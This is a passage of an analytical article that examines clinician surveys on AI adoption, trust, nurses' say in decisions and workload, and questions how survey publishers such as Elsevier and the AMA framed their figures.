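Elsevier's web page says that "AI has gone mainstream". Healthcare in Europe's *Clinician of the Future 2026* says the same and also calls AI "a routine part of their practice". "Mainstream" means that a large part of the profession has taken up AI, while "routine" means that clinicians use it as a matter of course.

AI use can fairly be called "mainstream" among doctors, 57% of whom use AI for work. Even if Elsevier's recruitment raised that figure by several points, AI use would still be common among them. The term is premature for nurses, since 59% of them don't use it.

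The survey supports describing AI use as "routine" for only a minority of clinicians. Between 27% and 44% frequently use at least one kind of AI tool, and the rest use AI occasionally or never. Many of the frequent users use it to read up on research or to study. The 17% who frequently use clinical-specific tools are perhaps the survey's closest measure of how many clinicians routinely use AI in patient care. That figure excludes people who regularly ask ChatGPT about their patients, and it may include some who use a clinical tool mainly to study.

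Respondents decide for themselves what the answer "frequently" means. A hospital doctor may take it to mean several times a shift, and a family doctor once a week. "Always" is less ambiguous. In 2025, only 9% of AI users chose it for generalist tools and 4% for clinical-specific ones, or about 4% and 2% of all clinicians.

A question about a fixed period would be a better test of routine use, because it means the same thing to everyone who answers. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing* reports that 74% of doctors and 70% of nurses use AI in the clinical setting at least once a week. Wolters Kluwer publishes UpToDate, so it has as much reason as Elsevier to welcome a high number.

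## Trust, training and nurses' say in decisions

Half of the clinicians in Elsevier's 2026 survey say that AI is improving patient care today, but only 37% call current AI tools trustworthy. At least 13% therefore say AI is improving care without calling the tools trustworthy. That position is reasonable because a doctor can save effort with a tool that drafts referral letters but sometimes gets a dose wrong, as long as the doctor reads each letter before sending it.

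### Trust in the tools

Trust in AI tools has not grown along with use. The share of clinicians who called the tools trustworthy was 40% in *Clinician of the Future 2025* and 37% in the 2026 survey. Among nurses it fell from 47% to 42%. Chance could explain both drops. Among doctors it was 32% in 2025. Elsevier appears to give doctors and nurses equal weight, so the 2026 figures imply about 32% again (twice 37%, minus 42%). Over the same period, the share of doctors using AI for work rose from 48% to 57%.

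If 57% of doctors use AI for work and about 32% find it trustworthy, at least 25% of all doctors use it without calling it trustworthy. They make up more than four in ten of the doctors who use it. Among nurses, 41% use AI and 42% trust it, so all the nurses who use it could also trust it.

Some of these doctors may be more consistent than they look. In 2025 Elsevier asked about tools "developed to support clinical decision-making". If the 2026 survey kept that wording, a doctor who uses ChatGPT only to polish manuscripts could doubt the clinical tools without doubting ChatGPT. Declining to call a tool trustworthy is also milder than calling it unreliable. In 2025 about half of clinicians said clinical-specific tools gave them useful answers, a fifth found the answers unhelpful, and just over a quarter found them unreliable.

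Many clinicians deal with their doubts by checking. In Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), 77% of 355 US doctors and nurses said they verify what AI tells them, mostly by looking in a trusted database or opening the cited sources. Checking uses up some of the time the tool saves. One North American doctor complained to Elsevier in 2025 of having to track down every reference because some AI tools invent them. (Whether the doubts match the tools' real error rates is a matter for blinded comparisons.)

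Elsevier also asked what would make clinicians trust AI tools more. 金 reported that the leading answers were ease of use (64%), comprehensive information (63%), safety (62%), transparency (61%) and high-quality sources (60%). On its *Clinician of the Future 2026* web page, the company calls these preferences "a clear mandate" for healthcare institutions and technology providers.

The five percentages don't help much in choosing between features. Each has a margin of error of more than 2 points, so features ranked next to each other could easily swap places if Elsevier repeated the survey. The percentages add up to 310%, which means that respondents endorsed about three of the five features on average.

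The results also depend on which answers the survey offered. The 2025 report listed twelve features, ranging from 56% to 68%. Automatic citation of references came first, followed by confidentiality of the data that clinicians enter, at 65% worldwide and 81% in the UK. The five features reported for 2026 include ease of use, which was not among the twelve in 2025, but not confidentiality. Clinicians are unlikely to have stopped caring about confidentiality within a year, so Elsevier probably changed the list.

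American nurses surveyed by the consulting firm McKinsey ranked their priorities quite differently. In *Transparency and trust for AI in nursing*, 54% of 521 frontline nurses wanted strong data security, and the same share wanted evidence that AI improves quality and safety. Only 30% chose user-friendly tools, which topped Elsevier's list. The answers varied by 27 percentage points, which makes them more useful than Elsevier's to a hospital with a limited budget. They suggest spending on security and on testing whether a tool helps patients before paying for a smoother interface.

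### How clinicians rate their institutions

Elsevier asked clinicians how well their institution provides digital tools (including AI), governs the use of AI and trains staff to use it. Governance here means the people and rules that decide which tools staff may use and who is responsible when something goes wrong. The figures by profession come from Fierce Healthcare:

| Share rating their institution well | All, 2025 | All, 2026 | Nurses, 2026 | Doctors, 2026 |
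|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to digital tools | 32% | 41% | 51% | 30% |
| AI governance | 29% | 40% | 51% | 27% |
| AI training | 30% | 32% | 46% | 18% |

The ratings for access and governance rose by 9 and 11 points, more than chance would normally produce, while the rating for training barely moved. In 2025, more clinicians called training a priority (62%) than anything else on this list, including access to tools (56%) and governance (55%). Hospitals seem to have bought software and written rules faster than they have trained staff to use them.

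Clinicians may rate governance as good without knowing the rules. In Wolters Kluwer's survey, only 27% of US doctors and nurses knew of a published policy on generative AI at their workplace, up from 21% in 2025. Nurses knew more than doctors about what the policies contained, which fits the gap in Elsevier's ratings. Nurses may also be more likely to attend compulsory training, but neither company has published figures on that.

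American nurses describe worse conditions than Elsevier's respondents do. The *2026 State of Nursing Report* (2026) from Incredible Health, a US nurse recruitment company, found that nearly half had received no training in the AI tools their employer introduced. Only 8% said their employer had communicated a clear AI strategy for their role, and one in five said that AI tools "just appear" without a plan or explanation. Elsevier's higher ratings are worldwide averages, raised partly by Asia, so they don't show that American hospitals do as well. In China, 54% of clinicians approved of their institution's digital tools, 57% of its AI governance and 48% of its training, according to 金.

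### Why nurses use AI less but like it more

Nurses answered more favourably than doctors on most of the AI questions that have figures for both groups. The two approximate figures below are calculated from the totals.

| View | Nurses | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| AI is improving patient care today | 53% | about 47% |
| Today's AI tools are trustworthy | 42% | about 32% |
| AI increases clinicians' autonomy | 46% | 37% |
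| AI will improve patient outcomes in two to three years | 59% | 53% |
| Clinicians who use AI will give better care in five to ten years | 61% | 55% |

Doctors were more hopeful than nurses that AI will save them time and that it will routinely analyse medical images, according to Advisory Board's *Why nurses lag behind doctors on AI* (2026).

Nurses' optimism about better care is also new. In 2025, 41% of all clinicians and 47% of doctors expected clinicians who use AI to give better care than those who don't, which implies that about 35% of nurses did. Elsevier asked about the next two to three years in 2025 and the next five to ten in 2026. The longer period should raise the figures for both nurses and doctors, but nurses' rose by about 26 points and doctors' by 8. Nurses may expect the benefits to arrive later, or a different mix of nurses may have answered.

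Nurses and doctors use AI for partly different tasks. Advisory Board reported that, among nurses who use AI, 42% use generalist tools for professional education and 40% for educating patients. A nurse experienced in wound care can quickly tell whether a leaflet on the subject is right, but a doctor who asks AI for a second opinion on a baffling case can't judge the answer so easily and may come away with more doubts about AI.

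Other surveys also suggest that doctors and nurses use AI for different tasks, but they show a good deal of overlap. eMarketer's *Nurses' AI use surges, but training and time-savings lag as skepticism remains* reports that in Incredible Health's survey of 2,240 US nurses, 13% used AI for clinical decision support and 37% for documentation. Wolters Kluwer found that 37% of US nurses use AI to check drug interactions, where a mistake is serious, and that 41% of doctors use it to check drug interactions or help with a diagnosis. A study would have to compare doctors and nurses who use AI for the same task to show that the difference in tasks causes the difference in attitude.

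Elsevier's preferred explanation for nurses' lower use of AI is that too few tools suit their work. A review in *BMC Nursing*, cited by Advisory Board, gives this some independent support, describing decision-support tools for nurses as still in their infancy. Monica Westhead, a managing director at Advisory Board, gave the example of AI scribes. A scribe can only record what it hears, and nursing schools don't teach nurses to describe aloud all the care they give, so it would miss a nurse silently turning a patient or checking a drip.

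This can explain why fewer nurses use AI, but not why they have a better opinion of it, since poorly fitting tools ought to make them less satisfied. Elsevier also has a commercial interest in this explanation. The company described current AI tools as focused on physicians in *Elsevier launches ClinicalKey Nursing AI, a new evidenced-based clinical AI solution*, which announced the worldwide launch of its nursing tool on 30 September 2026.

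Nurses have less experience with AI than doctors, so they may have seen fewer of its mistakes. In the *Survey of Registered Nurses 2025* by AMN Healthcare, an American staffing company, 28% of nurses were familiar with AI in healthcare and 46% were unfamiliar. Wolters Kluwer found in March 2026 that 18% of US nurses had never used generative AI at work, twice the share of doctors. Nurses were also less likely than doctors to worry that relying on AI would erode clinicians' skills (70% compared with 77%) and to name quality and reliability as a barrier to adopting it (41% compared with 52%).

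Elsevier's regional figures, though, suggest that trust is higher where more clinicians use AI. In 2025, 56% of clinicians in Asia-Pacific used AI for work and 49% found it trustworthy, while use in the US was 36% and only 20% of clinicians in North America found it trustworthy. Trust may lead to use rather than the reverse, and regions differ in many other ways. Still, doctors' trust also held steady as their use rose, so there is little sign that using AI makes clinicians trust it less. Comparing users and non-users within each profession would be a better test.

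Changes in how nurses rank their concerns about AI give no clear evidence that using it made them warier. The newsletter RN Forward suggested that nurses' worries have shifted with experience. It reported that lack of training had dropped to sixth, from third among American nurses in McKinsey's 2024 survey, and that 33% now named trust in AI's accuracy as a concern. But accuracy was already among the top concerns in 2024, according to *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, an article on Nurse.org.

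Geography can't explain much of the gap either. Before weighting, 42% of the nurses and 56% of the doctors in the 2025 survey came from Asia-Pacific, where clinicians are keenest on AI. North America, the most sceptical region, accounted for 22% of the nurses and 10% of the doctors. That mix should have made nurses look less favourable than doctors, but they were 15 percentage points more likely to find AI trustworthy. Recruitment could still explain some of the gap if more of the doctors came from the database of published authors and more of the nurses from the commercial panel, because the comparison would then partly be between people who write medical papers and people who don't.

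A general difference in outlook seems to fit the figures better, as nurses in this survey are more positive than doctors about many things besides AI. In 2025, 62% of nurses and 39% of doctors expected healthcare to become equitable, and 59% of nurses and 43% of doctors expected everyone to have easy access to it. Those gaps of 23 and 16 points are larger than the 15-point gap in trust in AI. In 2026, nurses were also more likely than doctors to say they had enough time to give good care.

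Much of nurses' enthusiasm for AI probably reflects a more hopeful outlook or a greater readiness to agree with survey statements. It doesn't extend to the claim that AI saves time, which is the benefit nurses could most easily judge from their own shifts. Elsevier's finding is therefore weak evidence that nurses will adopt AI once someone builds the right tool for them.

### Are nurses left out of decisions about AI?

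Elsevier's headline claim that AI adoption is leaving nurses out depends heavily on the 41% of nurses who say their views are rarely or never adequately represented. The press release, *Global study of clinicians by Elsevier finds nurses being left out*, uses the phrase "AI decision-making" for where this happens, but the evidence strongly favours the web page's broader wording, "organizational decision-making".

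The 41% almost certainly describes nurses' influence at work in general. Elsevier used this broader wording again on 28 May, in *What nurses need from AI now* (2026). Advisory Board, which drew on the Nurses Edition itself, wrote of an organisation's "decision-making processes". Axios, which saw the data first, wrote of organisational decisions, and Fierce Healthcare wrote of nurses who feel unheard in the workplace. The narrower wording appears in the press release and in coverage that follows it closely, such as Becker's ASC's *Nurses feel left out of AI adoption*.

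It is less clear what the matching figure for doctors, 19%, measures. Elsevier's web page and press release describe it as the share of doctors who think *nurses'* views go unrepresented, but Advisory Board and Fierce Healthcare understood it as the share who think their *own* views do. Elsevier's reading would mean that many doctors don't notice a problem that nurses feel, while the other would mean that doctors have more influence than nurses. Elsevier's reading is more likely because it knows what it asked, but neither is about AI in particular.

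Surveys that did cover AI better support the headline, at least in the US. Incredible Health found that only 8% of nurses say employers always include frontline staff in decisions about AI tools, but that figure excludes nurses whose hospitals usually consult staff. Nurse.org reported results on a less strict measure. It found that 19% of nurses believed that nurses have meaningful input into AI decisions and 41% were unsure, which leaves about 40% who believed they have none.

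Involving nurses might also increase their trust, but the evidence is limited. Incredible Health reports that nurses who help select tools tend to trust and use them more, but nurses who already like AI may be the ones who volunteer. In McKinsey's survey, 38% of nurses said that helping to design and improve the tools would raise their trust, while 54% wanted evidence of better care.

Nurses' organisations have asked for a say in decisions about AI mainly to protect patients and professional judgement. On 22 April 2026 the American Nurses Association brought nursing leaders together to discuss AI. They warned that poorly designed or hastily introduced tools could weaken nurses' critical thinking, and raised concerns about bias and unclear accountability, according to Awesome Capital's *Nurses fret AI overreliance could erode care, call for more guardrails* (2026). Axios reported that they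 also wanted continuing training and human oversight.

Unions have more direct ways to get nurses a say. Nurses in New York City won safeguards against AI in their contracts after a strike in February 2026. The distrust behind such demands predates most of the tools now in use. In early 2024, National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the US, surveyed more than 2,300 members. Firth's *Nurses Don't Trust Employers To Safely Implement AI Tools* reported that 60% did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI. By contrast, 51% of nurses in Elsevier's survey rate their institution's AI governance well, though union members may be warier of employers than other nurses.

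The Nursing and Midwifery Council, which regulates nurses in the UK, began asking them in June 2026 about their experience of AI at work (Harland, 2026, *NMC seeking insight on nurses’ use of AI*). Cleofas (2026), in *Nursing Organisations and AI Governance*, argues that professional bodies should play a larger role as intermediaries, bringing human rights into decisions about healthcare AI. This larger role would give nurses some influence over AI even where their hospital never consults them.

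### Assistant or replacement

Doctors and nurses agree far more about AI's eventual place in medicine. In the 2026 survey, 80% of respondents expect AI to become a critical assistant to clinicians within five to ten years rather than replace them, and 79% expect skill with AI tools to become an essential part of clinicians' training. The figures for nurses alone are 80% and 78%, so doctors must have answered almost identically. Only 18% of doctors rate their institution's AI training well, far below the share who expect AI skills to become essential to training.

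The question about replacement combined two predictions, that AI will be useful and that it won't replace clinicians. Someone who expects AI to take over and someone who expects it to be useless would both disagree, so the remaining 20% can't all be counted as expecting replacement. Clinicians also have a stake in the answer. The 80% figure reflects what they expect and perhaps hope for, but it is poor evidence of what AI will be able to do.

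The American Medical Association (AMA) takes the same position as the majority. In August 2026 it published a framework with the Digital Medicine Society on the role of physicians in the age of AI. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reported the framework's central argument that individual tasks will change, but physicians will remain responsible for human connection, clinical judgement and the proper use of technology. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department.

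Two days before Owens's report, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla made the opposite case in an opinion piece in the medical journal *JAMA*. They argued that generative AI already matches or beats doctors at five cognitive tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. They expected AI that can do this work on its own to be ready for some clinics by 2030. They also argued that keeping a doctor in charge may make care worse.

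A made-up example shows how that last claim could be true. Suppose an AI system gets 90 of 100 diagnoses right, and a doctor reviews them all. If the doctor corrects 4 of the 10 mistakes but overrules 9 of the correct answers, the pair gets 85 right, and patients would have done better with the AI alone. If the doctor still corrects 4 mistakes but overrules only 2 correct answers, the pair gets 92 right, and the review helps. The dispute is about which of these cases is closer to what happens with real patients.

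Whyte objected that some of the studies Emanuel and Khosla relied on were simulations rather than blinded experiments. That is a fair reason not to put AI in sole charge of patients now, though better studies could resolve it. Whyte also objected that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. Better studies would not resolve that objection, but it is a weaker answer to Emanuel and Khosla because their claim was about cognitive tasks. A doctor could remain essential for examining and comforting a patient while adding nothing to the diagnosis.

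At a summit in Washington on 29 September, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that AI could offer a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". He argued that AI can read a thousand-page record, which a physician cannot do in a six-minute visit. An executive from OpenAI, one of the event's sponsors, told the same audience that it is already malpractice not to get a second opinion from AI.

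The next day, the AMA and five other physician organisations rejected such claims in a joint statement that named nobody (Littrell, 2026, *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*). They said that portraying AI as inherently better informed, or doctors as unfit to decide without it, belittles physicians' expertise and could undermine patients' trust. But they also wrote that the technology has "tremendous potential". Like nurses, doctors want influence over how AI is introduced. In the AMA's own survey, 85% wanted a say in its adoption in their practice.

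Malpractice law gives doctors a reason for caution that the OpenAI executive's remark leaves out. Richard Anderson, who heads the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, pointed out in February that a doctor who follows AI advice that departs from the accepted standard of care, and harms a patient, has by definition violated that standard. If the patient does well, there is no lawsuit, but the doctor gets no legal credit for following the AI. Anderson expects AI to become part of the standard of care eventually, at different speeds in different places. Until then, a doctor who follows AI advice that departs from the standard takes a legal risk, even when that advice might be better.

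## Workload, exhaustion and plans to leave

Elsevier argues for AI partly by pointing to the pressure clinicians are under. In the 2026 survey, 61% were seeing more patients than a year earlier, and 39% said tiredness or exhaustion had impaired their ability to treat patients effectively. Yet 65% thought they had enough time to give good care. On its web page, *Clinician of the Future 2026*, Elsevier sums this up as "Pressure continues, but resilience is rising". Rising resilience would mean clinicians are coping better with the same pressure, but the figures could equally mean that the pressure has dropped a little.

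### Doctors, nurses and regions

Doctors and nurses are about equally likely to report seeing more patients, but doctors report more strain. The share seeing more patients is 61% both among nurses and overall, so it must be about 61% among doctors too. But 44% of doctors and 34% of nurses said they had been too tired to treat patients effectively, and 60% of doctors had enough time with patients, compared with 71% of nurses, according to Fierce Healthcare. The gap is wider for keeping up with medical advances, which 68% of doctors and 43% of nurses find hard. The figures for new technology are almost the same.

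Jan Herzhoff, who heads Elsevier's health business, told Fierce Healthcare that doctors carry an especially heavy burden of documentation and data. Their long hours may also contribute to the gap between doctors and nurses. In the 2022 report, *Clinician of the Future*, full-time clinicians worked an average of 50 hours a week, and doctors worked 58. In the same survey, 49% of doctors and 65% of nurses said they had a good work–life balance, so the gap already existed then. Part of it may arise because nurses answer more hopefully on most subjects.

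Clinicians do not feel shortest of time in the regions where patient numbers are growing fastest. In the Middle East and Africa, 68% were seeing more patients and 52% said tiredness had impaired their care, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Clinician of the Future 2026*, yet at least 65% had enough time. In North America, only 53% were seeing more patients, and only about half had enough time (49% in the US). In Brazil, 58% said tiredness had impaired their care. Elsevier's sample there is probably small, but even a margin of error of 10 points would leave Brazil well above the world average.

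Staff numbers don't explain this pattern, since United Nations data cited in the 2022 report show that North America has more than ten times as many clinicians per head as sub-Saharan Africa. North American clinicians may expect to spend longer with each patient, or they may lose more of the day to other work. Those in the US most often blamed administration for their lack of time. Two-thirds of them also reported medical misinformation among patients, compared with 51% worldwide. *Elsevier's Clinician of the Future 2025 Report* (Pennic, 2025) noted that American clinicians were more likely than average to spend time correcting patients' misconceptions.

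Elsevier's press release, *Global study of clinicians by Elsevier finds nurses being left out*, says that cases are getting more complex and calls this "an area where clinical-specific, evidence-based AI tools are designed to help". It cites the 53% of clinicians without enough time who report rising complexity. That group includes at most 35% of clinicians, so the 53% represents at most 19% of everyone surveyed. The matching figure in 2025 was 57%, so the comparison doesn't show that the complaint is becoming more common.

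### Which pressures have eased

| Measure | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough time to give good care | 51% | 61% | 64% | 65% |
| Considering leaving current role | 31% | 37% | 31% | 24% |
| Tiredness has impaired care | – | – | 47% | 39% |
| Seeing more patients | – | – | 69% (than two years ago) | 61% (than one year ago) |

The last row can't show a trend, because Elsevier shortened the period of comparison. Most clinicians' caseloads are still rising. Doctors reported seeing an average of 22 patients a day in 2023 and 24 in 2024, according to *Clinician of the Future 2025*.

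The 8-point fall in tiredness is better evidence of relief. It is about twice as large as chance would normally produce. Elsevier's description of the result includes the words "or exhaustion" only in 2026, and if they were new to the question, they should have raised the share of clinicians who agreed. The season should have raised it too, because the 2026 survey ran through the northern winter, when many hospitals are busiest.

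The share of clinicians who say they have enough time for patients has risen 14 percentage points since the first survey, which they answered at the end of 2021, during the pandemic. Ten of those points came by 2023. In Europe, the share rose from 31% in 2022 to 52% in 2025, then stayed at about half.

The survey seems to have asked about leaving in the same words in 2022 and 2026. In 2022, clinicians said whether they agreed that they were considering leaving their current role "within the next 2-3 years", and 金 gives the same period for 2026. Healio's *Global report on future of health care anticipates considerable changes* (2022) gave the 2022 result as "one in three". The 981 people who agreed made up 35% of respondents. Weighting reduced this to 31%, mainly by counting responses from Asia-Pacific more heavily, where only 19% were considering leaving.

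Elsevier called the 2025 figure an improvement on 2023, but it only returned the share of clinicians considering leaving to its 2022 level. The 24% in 2026 is the first figure below that level. A change in regional weights is very unlikely to have caused the 7-point drop from 2025. In that year, 46% of clinicians in North America and 43% in Europe were considering leaving. If the Asia-Pacific figure was still near 19%, Elsevier would have had to shift more than a quarter of the total weight from those two regions to Asia-Pacific to produce the drop. A different mix of respondents within each region could still have caused it.

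Many of those who leave a role stay in healthcare. In 2022, 39% of those considering a move expected to leave the profession, or about 12% of all clinicians. In 2025, 45% did, or about 14% of all clinicians. The share of all clinicians expecting to retire grew from about 7% to 11%, while the share expecting to do something else outside healthcare fell from about 6% to 3%. An older group of respondents in 2025 would produce the same shift, so clinicians haven't necessarily begun retiring earlier.

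### Burnout and shortages in other sources

American surveys also suggest that strain on doctors has eased from a high level. *52% of physicians still feel overworked*, from Becker's ASC Review, reports that the share of US physicians citing overwork or burnout fell from 67% in 2024 to 63% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. The share thinking of leaving clinical practice fell from 50% to 39% and then to 33%. The latest drop of 6 points is close to the 7-point drop in Elsevier's worldwide figure.

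Doximity, an online network for American doctors, found the opposite trend. Between 2023 and 2026, the share intending to retire early rose from 33% to 54% among women and from 29% to 42% among men. Both trends could be real, because Elsevier asked only about the next two to three years. A 45-year-old surgeon who plans to stop at 58 intends to retire early but would answer "no" to Elsevier's question.

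Doctors can enjoy their work and still object to its conditions. *Are physicians happy with the state of the medical industry?* (Becker's Physician Leadership) describes a survey of more than 1,000 US physicians that the medical website Medscape published in August 2026. About seven in ten were dissatisfied with how they could manage their one-on-one time with patients, but about 75% enjoyed treating them. Elsevier's worldwide results show a similar mix, with 78% of clinicians satisfied or very satisfied with their careers. Medical Economics (2026) reported in June that US clinicians named burnout as the greatest threat to the health system over the next one to two years, even though national burnout rates were falling.

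The *SoMEP barometer survey 2025 report* from the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK, found that 36% said they could progress in their careers the way they wanted, down from 39% a year earlier. Workload was the most common barrier, cited by 54%. The share citing lack of progression as a reason for considering a move abroad rose from 40% to 52%. A commentator quoted in Healthcare Management's *Risk of exodus of 'disillusioned' doctors* said that some measures had improved in recent years, but that two in five doctors found it difficult each week to provide sufficient care.

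None of these surveys measures how many clinicians a country lacks. *Clinician of the Future 2025* notes that the World Health Organization expects a global shortage of 11 million health workers by 2030, mostly in poorer countries. Elsevier surveys relatively few clinicians in those countries. In 2022, only 128 of its 2,838 respondents worked in the Middle East and Africa. The countries it covers least could therefore have a severe shortage even as its overall figures ease.

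The 2025 report also cites a McKinsey Health Institute estimate that AI could free up as much time as two million additional health workers would provide. Even if all that time became available where staff are scarcest, it would cover less than a fifth of the projected shortfall.

### Does pressure lead clinicians to use AI?

Elsevier's article *What nurses need from AI now* has the heading "Interest in AI is driven by workload", followed by the shares of nurses who are seeing more patients and struggling to keep up. Those figures show that many nurses are under pressure, but not that the nurses under pressure are the most interested in AI.

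Many clinicians hope that AI will reduce their workload. The American Medical Association found that seven in ten US doctors see opportunities for AI to automate tasks that contribute to burnout. One North American doctor told Elsevier in 2025 that getting rid of paperwork would make the job far more tolerable, adding, "Documentation is probably the single thing I hate most about my job." Such hopes are a plausible motive for trying AI, but they don't establish that overworked clinicians use it more than others do.

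Comparisons between groups conflict. Doctors are more tired than nurses and use AI more, which fits Elsevier's account. But across countries, AI use is mostly lower where clinicians have less time. In 2025, 79% of clinicians in China had enough time for good care and 71% used AI for work. In the US, where time is much scarcer, 36% used it. US clinicians were also less likely to expect AI to save them time (58%, compared with 77% in China).

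National averages can mislead here, because the places where clinicians have more time may also have better software. Suppose two hospitals each employ 100 clinicians:

| Hospital | Short of time | Of these, use AI | Not short of time | Of these, use AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well equipped | 20 | 16 (80%) | 80 | 56 (70%) |
| Poorly equipped | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| Both together | 100 | 48 (48%) | 100 | 62 (62%) |

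Within each hospital, clinicians who are short of time are more likely to use AI, but they are less likely to in the combined figures because most of them work in hospitals where little AI is available. Differences between countries could hide a link between pressure and AI use in the same way.

A lack of time can also keep clinicians from starting to use AI. According to *Clinician of the Future 2025*, almost half of clinicians in the 2024 survey had not yet used AI for work because they lacked the time. An overworked nurse may not have an hour to learn a new tool, even if it would save that hour within a month.

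Most of the gain in time for patients came before the 2023 report, and only 26% of clinicians used AI for work even in 2024, so the end of the pandemic emergency is a likelier cause of that early gain than AI. Tiredness has fallen since 2025 as frequent use of AI has risen. AI could have contributed to that fall, but so could better staffing or a change in who answered the survey.

A direct check would compare users and non-users of AI within the same profession and country. Elsevier says its 2025 databook gives results for doctors and nurses, for regions and for six countries, but doesn't mention a breakdown by AI use, so the comparison would probably require individual responses. Even then, a higher rate of exhaustion among users could mean that tired clinicians turn to AI, that checking its answers tires them, or that the busiest specialties have the most tools. The survey can't separate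 these explanations because Elsevier asks about workload and AI at the same time.

### Fewer clinicians expect AI to save them time

In 2025, 70% of clinicians expected AI to save them time within two to three years. In 2026, 70% of doctors and 55% of nurses expected this, an average of about 63% if the two professions count equally. The drop from 70% to 63% is larger than chance would normally produce.

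Nurses probably account for most or all of the drop in the share of clinicians who expect AI to save time. In 2025, 61% of nurses said that AI tools for clinical decisions already saved time, compared with 53% of doctors. If nurses were also at least as likely as doctors to expect future savings, at least 70% of them did, and that share has since fallen by 15 points or more. Doctors' expectations would then have held steady or risen.

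In 2025, 57% of all clinicians said that clinical-specific AI tools already saved time, which Pennic listed as a perceived benefit. But only about 36% had ever used such a tool for work (76% of the 48% who used AI), so at least a fifth of clinicians credited the tools with saving time without having used one on the job. Some may have been thinking of ChatGPT or of colleagues' reports. Trials that time clinicians' work with and without AI are a better guide to the savings.

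Elsevier's press release says the lower figure for nurses is "likely caused by a lack of new AI tools developed for nurses", or by nurses' view that current tools don't benefit them in their role. It supports the first explanation by quoting Amy Hall, dean of nursing at Franciscan Missionaries of Our Lady University, who sees "a clear lack" of such tools. Hall reviewed the report but had no part in producing it, according to Axios. Her opinion as an outside expert carries some weight, but it is about the market for nursing tools and doesn't show why nurses answered as they did.

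The difficulties nurses report give some support to the second explanation. TechTarget's *Less than half of nurses are using AI, despite interest* lists excessive administration (64%), a lack of support staff (56%) and patients' increasingly complex needs (56%). AI might help with administration, and 40% of the nurses who use clinical-specific tools already use them for documentation. It can do much less about the lack of support staff, because writing notes faster doesn't provide more people to lift and wash patients.

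Both explanations account for a low figure better than for a fall. Nurses also had few tools of their own in 2025, and their jobs have not changed much in a year. Some may have tried AI since then and found that it saved less time than they had hoped, or the 692 nurses who answered in 2026 may have been more doubtful than the 425 who answered in 2025. 金 interprets the overall fall as a sign that clinicians now care more about AI's practical value than its technical potential. But saving time is a practical benefit, so such a shift should have made clinicians pay more attention to time savings, not expect less of them.

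## What other surveys of clinicians find

In January 2026, while Elsevier was still collecting answers, the American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed US doctors about AI. Its headline figure was 81%, compared with 57% of doctors in Elsevier's survey. Other surveys since the start of 2025 have put clinicians' use of AI between 25% and 91%. The surveys reached different people and asked different questions, and the wording probably accounts for a good part of the spread.

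### The AMA's 81%

The American Medical Association (AMA) announced in a press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), that 81% of physicians "use AI in their practices", more than double the 38% of 2023. In its survey report, the AMA labels the same 81% "any awareness or use of AI". The figure is the sum of the 72% of physicians who currently use AI for at least one of 17 listed tasks and the 9% who were unsure which AI uses their practice offers.

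A doctor who doesn't know what the practice offers may be using AI without realising it, for instance inside the patient record system. The same answer also fits a doctor who has never touched it. The 72% is the better measure of use, and it changes the trend:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI for at least one listed task | 38% | 48% | 72% |
| Unsure what the practice offers | not an option | 18% | 9% |
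| No use | 62% | 34% | 19% |
| Doctors who answered | 1,081 | 1,183 | 1,342 |

Reported use has nearly doubled since 2023. The press release's figure of "more than double" comes from comparing a 2026 figure that includes unsure doctors with a 2023 figure that excludes them.

An older AMA article is confusing for the same reason. In *Ready for health AI?*, Robeznieks (2025) put AI use at 72% among employed doctors and 64% among those in private practice. Both figures are far above the 48% who named a use in 2024, so they must include respondents who were unsure. The 72% for employed doctors matches the 2026 figure only by coincidence.

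The rise in the average number of uses per doctor, from 1.1 to 2.3, sounds as if each user now does twice as much with AI. But the average seems to cover everyone who answered, including doctors who use none. The seven commonest uses alone add up to 179%, or 1.79 per doctor asked. If 2.3 were the average among users only, the average for all doctors would be 0.72 × 2.3, or about 1.66, which is less than those seven uses already come to. Dividing by the share of users gives the average per user, assuming the AMA calculated the 2023 figure in the same way:

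2023: 1.1 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 2.9 uses

2026: 2.3 ÷ 0.72 ≈ 3.2 uses

So most of the rise comes from more doctors using AI. The typical user has added few uses, and some of that increase could be because the AMA lengthened its list from 15 uses to 17 in 2026.

| Use | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
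| Billing codes, charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of a patient's chart | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Use of AI for research summaries has tripled and is now the most common use the AMA lists. The AMA sorts uses by task, so its figures don't separate generalist tools such as ChatGPT from clinical-specific ones such as OpenEvidence. Among doctors who thought research summaries relevant to their work, 70% expected to be using AI for them by the end of 2026. For help with diagnosis, the figure was 45%. Both figures include doctors who had already started.

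In its account of the method, AMA (2026) doesn't explain how it recruited doctors, how many it invited or whether it weighted the answers. It does disclose that it counted partly completed questionnaires in 2026 but only complete ones in earlier years. Of the 1,692 doctors who took part, the results on AI use leave out 350. If those 350 were half as likely to use AI as the doctors who answered, about 65% of the whole sample would be users.

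The AMA also warns that some of the change between years may reflect doctors getting better at recognising AI. In the table, use rose by 24 points from 2024 to 2026, while the unsure group shrank by 9. Nine points of the rise could therefore come from doctors who were already using AI in 2024 and have since found out. The other 15 match a fall in the share reporting no use, though some of those doctors may also have had AI in their software in 2024 without knowing it.

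### British general practitioners

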